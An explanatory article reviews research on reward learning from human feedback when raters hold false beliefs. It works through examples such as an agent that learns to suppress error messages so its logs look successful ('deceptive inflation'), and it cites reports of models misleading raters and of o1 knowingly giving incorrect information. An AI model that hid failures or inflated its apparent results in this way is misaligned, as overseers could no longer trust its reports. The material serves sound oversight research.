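Companies that train chatbots and AI agents mostly learn what people want by asking them to judge the AI's behaviour. In **reinforcement learning from human feedback**, or RLHF, a rater sees two examples of that behaviour, such as two answers to a question, and picks the better one. A computer fits a reward function to many such choices, and then trains the AI to earn as much of that reward as it can. The usual method treats raters as Boltzmann-rational. If $G(\xi)$ is the **return** of a run $\xi$, meaning its total reward from start to finish, the probability that a rater prefers $\xi$ to another run $\xi'$ is:

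$$P(\xi \succ \xi') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[G(\xi) - G(\xi')]\big)}$$

The true-state model assumes that raters compare what the AI actually did. But someone who reads a coding agent's summary has not seen every command the agent ran, so they can only compare what they believe it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a case from 2017 in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Some raters thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

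False beliefs do more damage here than when an onlooker misreads Ruth's walk to the café, because training changes the AI's behaviour to earn more of the learned reward, while Ruth does not change hers to suit the onlooker's theory. If raters overrate some kind of behaviour, the AI is likely to learn it.

### A log with the errors missing

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, apply the belief-based model to raters. The rater sees observations $o$, forms a belief $B(\xi \mid o)$ about which run produced them, and works out what return to expect:

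$$G_B(o) = \sum_\xi B(\xi \mid o)\, G(\xi)$$

The rater then compares these expected returns using the same formula as before. The model averages values before allowing for error, like the rule under which Jill prescribes the safe drug. The belief can be any probability distribution, so the model does not require raters to reason well.

In their main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then a second package. The driver is worth 1 to the rater. The second package adds 10 if it installs and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also run the second installation with error messages switched off, so that the log shows a success but not a failure. Suppose a hidden failure is worth 1 less to the rater than a visible one. The rater reads only the log. If it shows only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have hidden a failure.

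Suppose that the second installation works half the time, and that the rater thinks both explanations of a silent log are equally likely. The rater then values a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Suppose instead that the installation works one time in ten, and that the rater is 90 per cent sure a silent log means the installation failed. The table gives the average return of each policy and how good it looks to the rater.

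| | Works half the time: true | Looks | Works one time in ten: true | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try the package, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try the package, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case the best policy logs errors, but hiding them looks better to the rater. Training that assumes the rater sees everything will therefore teach the agent to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues call this **deceptive inflation**, meaning that a policy looks better to raters than the best policy does, and that they overestimate it by more, on average, than they overestimate the best policy.

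A rater who is fairly suspicious of silent logs will still train the agent to hide its errors. A logged failure is worth −4, so the agent does better by hiding a failure whenever the rater values a silent log above −4. The rater will do so unless they are more than 83 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure, so being 80 per cent sure is not enough.

In the second case the package is not worth attempting. But if the agent stops after installing the driver, the log shows nothing about the package, and this rater is very suspicious when nothing is shown. The trained agent therefore attempts an installation that nearly always fails and logs the failure, because the rater judges a visible failure slightly less harshly than a missing record. This is **overjustification**, in which the agent gives up real value to stop the rater underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral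 student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever training settles on a policy that looks best but isn't, provided that each state always produces the same observation and the truly best policy does not also look best. The core of the proof is short. Let $J$ be a policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ how good it looks. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the average amounts by which raters overestimate and underestimate it. Then:

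$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. Either $E^+$ is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ is smaller, which is overjustification. The argument holds whether or not the agent intends to mislead anyone. It also applies to direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains the AI on raters' choices without a separate reward model.

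Some evidence of this comes from language models. Lang and Forré cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models misled people with limited time or skill to check answers and programs into overrating the work. Lang and colleagues mention OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which found that o1 sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important. This finding concerns a model that the public used, but it does not show that raters' false beliefs caused the behaviour.

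### Knowing what the rater believes

If a learner were given what raters believe when they see each log, it could use those beliefs to look for the rewards that explain their choices. Lang and colleagues show that this helps, but more than one set of rewards may still fit.

In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off the error messages. If the rater thinks the two equally likely, their choices show only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 on average. A rater who values both at 10 would make the same choices as one who values a success at 0 with error messages on and at 20 with them off. An agent trained on the second set of values would switch the messages off. More ratings would not help, because the logs are the same for both kinds of success.

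In general, the learner can't rule out a change $G'$ to the returns if some reward function could produce it and the rater's beliefs average it to zero for every possible observation:

$$\sum_\xi B(\xi \mid o)\, G'(\xi) = 0 \quad \text{for every } o$$

Lang and colleagues tried both kinds of training in four small simulations. Training that used the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of them, while training that assumed the rater saw everything never found it. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because several reward functions still fitted the feedback. Training with the rater's beliefs failed when the installation worked half the time and the rater was undecided about silent logs. The learner had the exact beliefs and choice probabilities of a simulated rater, so the results show only that the correction can work under ideal conditions.

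Nobody could supply such exact beliefs for a real person. But a further proof shows that if the beliefs leave no ambiguity, a small enough error in the beliefs the learner assumes causes only a small error in the inferred returns. The possible error in the returns grows as the beliefs come closer to leaving an ambiguity, much as Hong and colleagues' limit on reward errors weakens when different rewards produce similar behaviour.

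### Beliefs about features

People who read a thousand-line log do not assign a probability to every sequence of events that might have produced it. Lang and Forré think it more realistic that they judge a few general **features**, such as whether the program works and whether it is secure. If $\epsilon_k(o)$ is how strongly the rater believes feature $k$ to be present and $R_k$ is what that feature is worth to them, their rating is:

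$$G_B(o) = \sum_k \epsilon_k(o)\, R_k$$

The true return applies the same $R_k$ to the features actually present. Given the features the rater noticed, a learner can solve for $R_k$ and then compute the true return.

In one example, a rater gives a valid program a score of 2 because they miss its security flaw. A learner that accounts for this oversight can infer that validity is worth 2, but it learns nothing about flaws, and a reward function that favours adding them would fit just as well. If the rater notices the same flaw in a second valid program and gives it −6, the flaw must be worth −8. The learner can then lower the first program's score to −6 too, which is more accurate than the rater's score.

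A single noticed flaw is enough here because the method can work even if the rater still makes mistakes. It only requires that the features raters perceive across all the examples are varied enough to be scaled and then added or subtracted to reproduce the features of every possible run. Lang and Forré call a belief model **complete** when it meets this condition.

The learner still needs to know what the rater noticed. Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a substitute for the rater's features if the substitute is complete and a fixed linear formula converts it into both the rater's real features and the rater's beliefs about them. They suggest looking for a substitute inside large pretrained models, because researchers have found linear formulas, called sparse autoencoders, that turn a language model's internal activity into features people can understand.

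This is a proposal for future experiments, and the harder part is probably the conversion to the rater's beliefs. A model that reads code well will represent the flaw in the first program, but to be useful here it must also represent that this rater would miss the flaw.

### A learner that is unsure as well

The learner may not know exactly what happened either. When an assistant talks to a user, it sees the user's text and clicks but not their goals or understanding. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that estimates hidden states by Bayes' rule, using a slightly wrong model of the world learned from data. In their theory, raters choose as if they held the beliefs that a correct model would give, so only the learner is mistaken.

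They prove a limit on the error in the inferred rewards, which has three parts:

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C_1}{\sqrt{N}} + C_2\, \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\zeta}} + C_3 \sqrt{\zeta}$$

$N$ is the number of comparisons, $\varepsilon$ limits the learner's average error in its beliefs, and $\zeta$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons barely distinguish some rewards. Collecting more comparisons shrinks only the first part. With the value of $\zeta$ that the proof uses, the other two parts are roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, so the learner has to cut the error in its beliefs to a quarter to halve them. Beyond a certain number of comparisons, it would do better to improve its model of the world than to hire more raters. (This is an upper limit, so the actual error may be smaller.)

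The proof also needs the learner's errors to fade instead of building up from step to step. Let $\kappa_P$ measure how much the possible next states overlap when the world starts from two different states, taking the worst pair, and let $\kappa_O$ measure the same for observations. Each runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1. The condition is:

$$(1 - \kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_O) < 1$$

If $\kappa_P$ is 0.8 and $\kappa_O$ is 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.5, and the expected belief error never exceeds twice the limit for a single step. But in the software example, a finished job stays finished, while a job that has just begun moves on to something else. The two states never lead to the same next state, so $\kappa_P$ is zero and the guarantee does not apply. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for nearly predictable worlds, which would include many computer tasks.

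### What the rater expects after the clip ends

Even a rater who sees everything in a recording may be wrong about what would happen next. This matters because raters often compare short clips of a longer task. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three ways in which a rater might score a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$:

| Score | Formula | What the rater judges |
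|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$ | Only the rewards within the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_t \big[Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)\big]$ | How each action compares with the best one available |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$ | The rewards within the clip, plus what they expect afterwards |

Here $V$ is the value the rater expects from a state onwards, and that expectation may be wrong. Partial return is the usual assumption in RLHF. Marklund and Van Roy doubt it, partly because a chess player comparing two clips would surely look at the final positions. They also point to a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, in which reward functions fitted on this assumption came to include rewards that were only anticipated, which suggests that raters look ahead.

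In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach treasure quickly. A simpler version uses a corridor of eight cells. The robot starts in cell 2, the treasure in cell 8 is worth 10, and each step subtracts 1. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right. One rater knows the corridor has a wall at each end. Another wrongly thinks it wraps around, so a robot leaving cell 1 on the left would appear in cell 8.

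| | Clip A: one step left | Clip B: two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, either rater | −1 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return, knows about the walls | −1 + 3 = 2 | −2 + 6 = 4 |
| Bootstrapped return, thinks the corridor wraps | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 6 = 4 |

If the raters used partial return, both would prefer A only because it is shorter. If they used bootstrapped return, the first would prefer B and the second would prefer A, even though they want the same thing.

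A learner can discover that the two raters want the same thing from their choices between clips that end in the same cell. What a rater expects to happen after that cell adds the same amount to both clips' scores, so the choice depends only on the rewards within the clips. Once the learner has those rewards, it can use choices between clips that end in different cells to work out what each rater expects. The second rater's mistake shows up as a high value for cell 1, and a robot that knows about the walls can ignore that value and pursue the treasure.

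This separation is impossible when a rater uses cumulative advantage. Suppose two clips both start and end in cell 1, but the robot pushes against the left wall in one and stands still in the other. Under bootstrapped return, the second rater is indifferent between them because both score −1 + 9. Under cumulative advantage, the same rater prefers the push by 1, because pushing left would be the right decision if the corridor wrapped. A learner that knows the wall is solid can only infer that this rater likes robots to push against walls.

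### Two axioms and a theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that bootstrapped return separates goals from beliefs for any rater who satisfies two axioms:

- **Reward representation.** A reward function expresses the rater's preferences between whole futures, which never end. The rater prefers the future with the higher average reward, or, if the averages are equal, the one with the higher total reward in comparison.
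- **Alignment.** The rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They imagine every future using the same rules and the same policy, either of which may be wrong.

It follows that some reward function $r$ and value function $V$ reproduce all the rater's choices between clips, and that in any such pair, $r$ represents the rater's preferences between whole futures.

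To see why, let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step that the rater expects in the long run. How far an imagined future exceeds this average is:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[r(s_t, a_t) - \bar r\,\big] + V(s_T)$$

This is a bootstrapped return with $r - \bar r$ as the reward. The rater's false beliefs affect $\bar r$ and $V$, but subtracting the same number from the reward at every step does not change which endless future is better.

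The proof therefore needs $\bar r$ to be the same after every clip, which means the rater must think that nothing in a clip changes the long-run average. Someone who watches a robot break an arm that nobody will repair expects a lower average afterwards, so the theorem does not cover that person's choices. This is a serious gap, since permanent damage is one of the things people most want a robot to avoid.

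The rater must also keep the same beliefs while watching. The second rater might learn from a clip of the robot bumping into the wall that the corridor doesn't wrap, and their later choices would then follow a different $V$. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling this kind of learning as an extension. They also assume that the rater sees the true state throughout, and leave hidden errors to future work.

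Finally, the theorem covers raters who judge as the axioms describe. The next table shows what happens when the learner assumes one kind of score and the rater uses another. "Yes" means that, with unlimited data, the learned reward function matches the rater's goals.

| What the rater uses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
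|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct | Only if the rater's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption of the three, because partial return is the special case of it where $V$ is zero everywhere. But it cannot help with a mistaken rater who judges decisions instead of outcomes, like the one who approves of pushing against the wall.

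Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters who wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom thought the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same rewards from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid with only 25 rewards. Learning was slower when the raters' expectations about the future varied more between states, and faster when the two clips being compared ended in the same place. Pairing clips that end in the same place would be an easy improvement if the same holds for human raters.

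### What raters think the agent can do

A rater's view of how capable the agent is also affects what they expect to happen after a clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Suppose the cliff road is worth 10 if the car stays on it and −100 if it falls, while the inland road is worth 5. If the car falls 2 per cent of the time, the cliff road is worth 7.8 on average and is the better choice. If it falls 10 per cent of the time, the cliff road is worth −1 on average. A rater who thinks the car drives better than it does may therefore train it to take the cliff road when the inland road is better.

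In their model, the rater imagines a policy $\pi_b$ that the agent will follow after training, and judges each action by its advantage under that policy:

$$P(\sigma \succ \sigma') = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{\sigma} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t, a_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{\sigma} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t, a_t)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{\sigma'} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t, a_t)\big)}$$

Here $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the two clips, and $A^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than what the imagined agent would do on average in state $s$.

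Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal beliefs as those that lead to the best trained agent. If the rater's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by $\delta$, they prove that the trained agent's expected return satisfies:

$$J \ge J_{\text{best}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent loses at most $\delta$ each time it reaches the state where the rater was wrong, and the discounted number of visits is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total loss is at most ten times the rater's error. The proof assumes that raters compare single actions without random errors and that the agent learns a separate choice for each state. In a neural network, a mistake about one state could also change what the agent does in others.

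They also simulated agents that sometimes moved at random on a grid with cliffs. At three of the four levels of randomness, a rater who assumed the correct level got the best results. At the fourth, 10 per cent, a rater who assumed a perfect agent did better (3.11 against 1.47). Excessive pessimism could do more harm than excessive optimism. For a perfect agent, a rater who expected half of its moves to be random cut the average return from 7.92 to 3.47. For an agent that moved at random half the time, a rater who expected perfection lowered the return only from −7.36 to −8.45.

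This seems to conflict with Marklund and Van Roy, who want to remove the rater's expectations from what the AI learns. The two approaches use the ratings differently. If the learner extracts a reward function from them, the car can plan a route that suits its own ability, so the rater does not need to consider how well it drives. Dandekar and colleagues instead trained the agent's policy directly on the choices, so no later step corrects a rater's mistaken view of the agent.

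### Priming people about a self-driving car

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether such beliefs affect real people's choices. They randomly assigned 259 participants to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

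After attention checks, 146 participants remained, and the researchers randomly removed eight more to leave 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extreme confidence.

| Groups compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| Good driving and crash | 0.015 |
| Crash and control | 0.229 |
| Good driving and control | 0.847 |

People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving. The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues describe as small. This means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash was more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the study does not show which video changed people's choices, or whether both did.

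The crash may also have made people more nervous about driving in general. To check this, the researchers asked participants who had seen a video to say which skills the car still needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate how safe their answers made the car sound. The ratings were lower after the crash video, which suggests the video changed what people thought of this car. But the study measured only preferences, so it cannot show which group's preferences would have trained a better driver.

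It is still more direct evidence about raters than exists for the other models. Lang and colleagues tested their model on simulated raters, as did Marklund and Van Roy. Zolnouri and Cayci used synthetic data, and Lang and Forré's work is purely theoretical. The case for modelling raters' beliefs therefore rests mainly on proofs and small simulations, along with reports of AI behaviour misleading people. None of these five works shows that a belief model improves an AI trained on the judgements of real people.

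Dandekar and colleagues recommend the simpler remedy of showing raters recordings of the agent's current behaviour before they judge it. Lang and colleagues' theory gives this some support. They prove that a rater who knew the agent's exact policy and the rules of its environment, and who reasoned perfectly, would on average value the policy correctly even without seeing what it did. If the rater in the first installation example knew that the agent always hid its errors, they would infer from a silent log that the installation had failed, and would value the policy at 3, its true value.

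Real raters will never know an agent that well. The agent's behaviour also keeps changing during training, so raters would need new recordings throughout. The recordings also have to be a fair sample, because a company that left out the failures could use the same procedure to make raters trust the agent too much.
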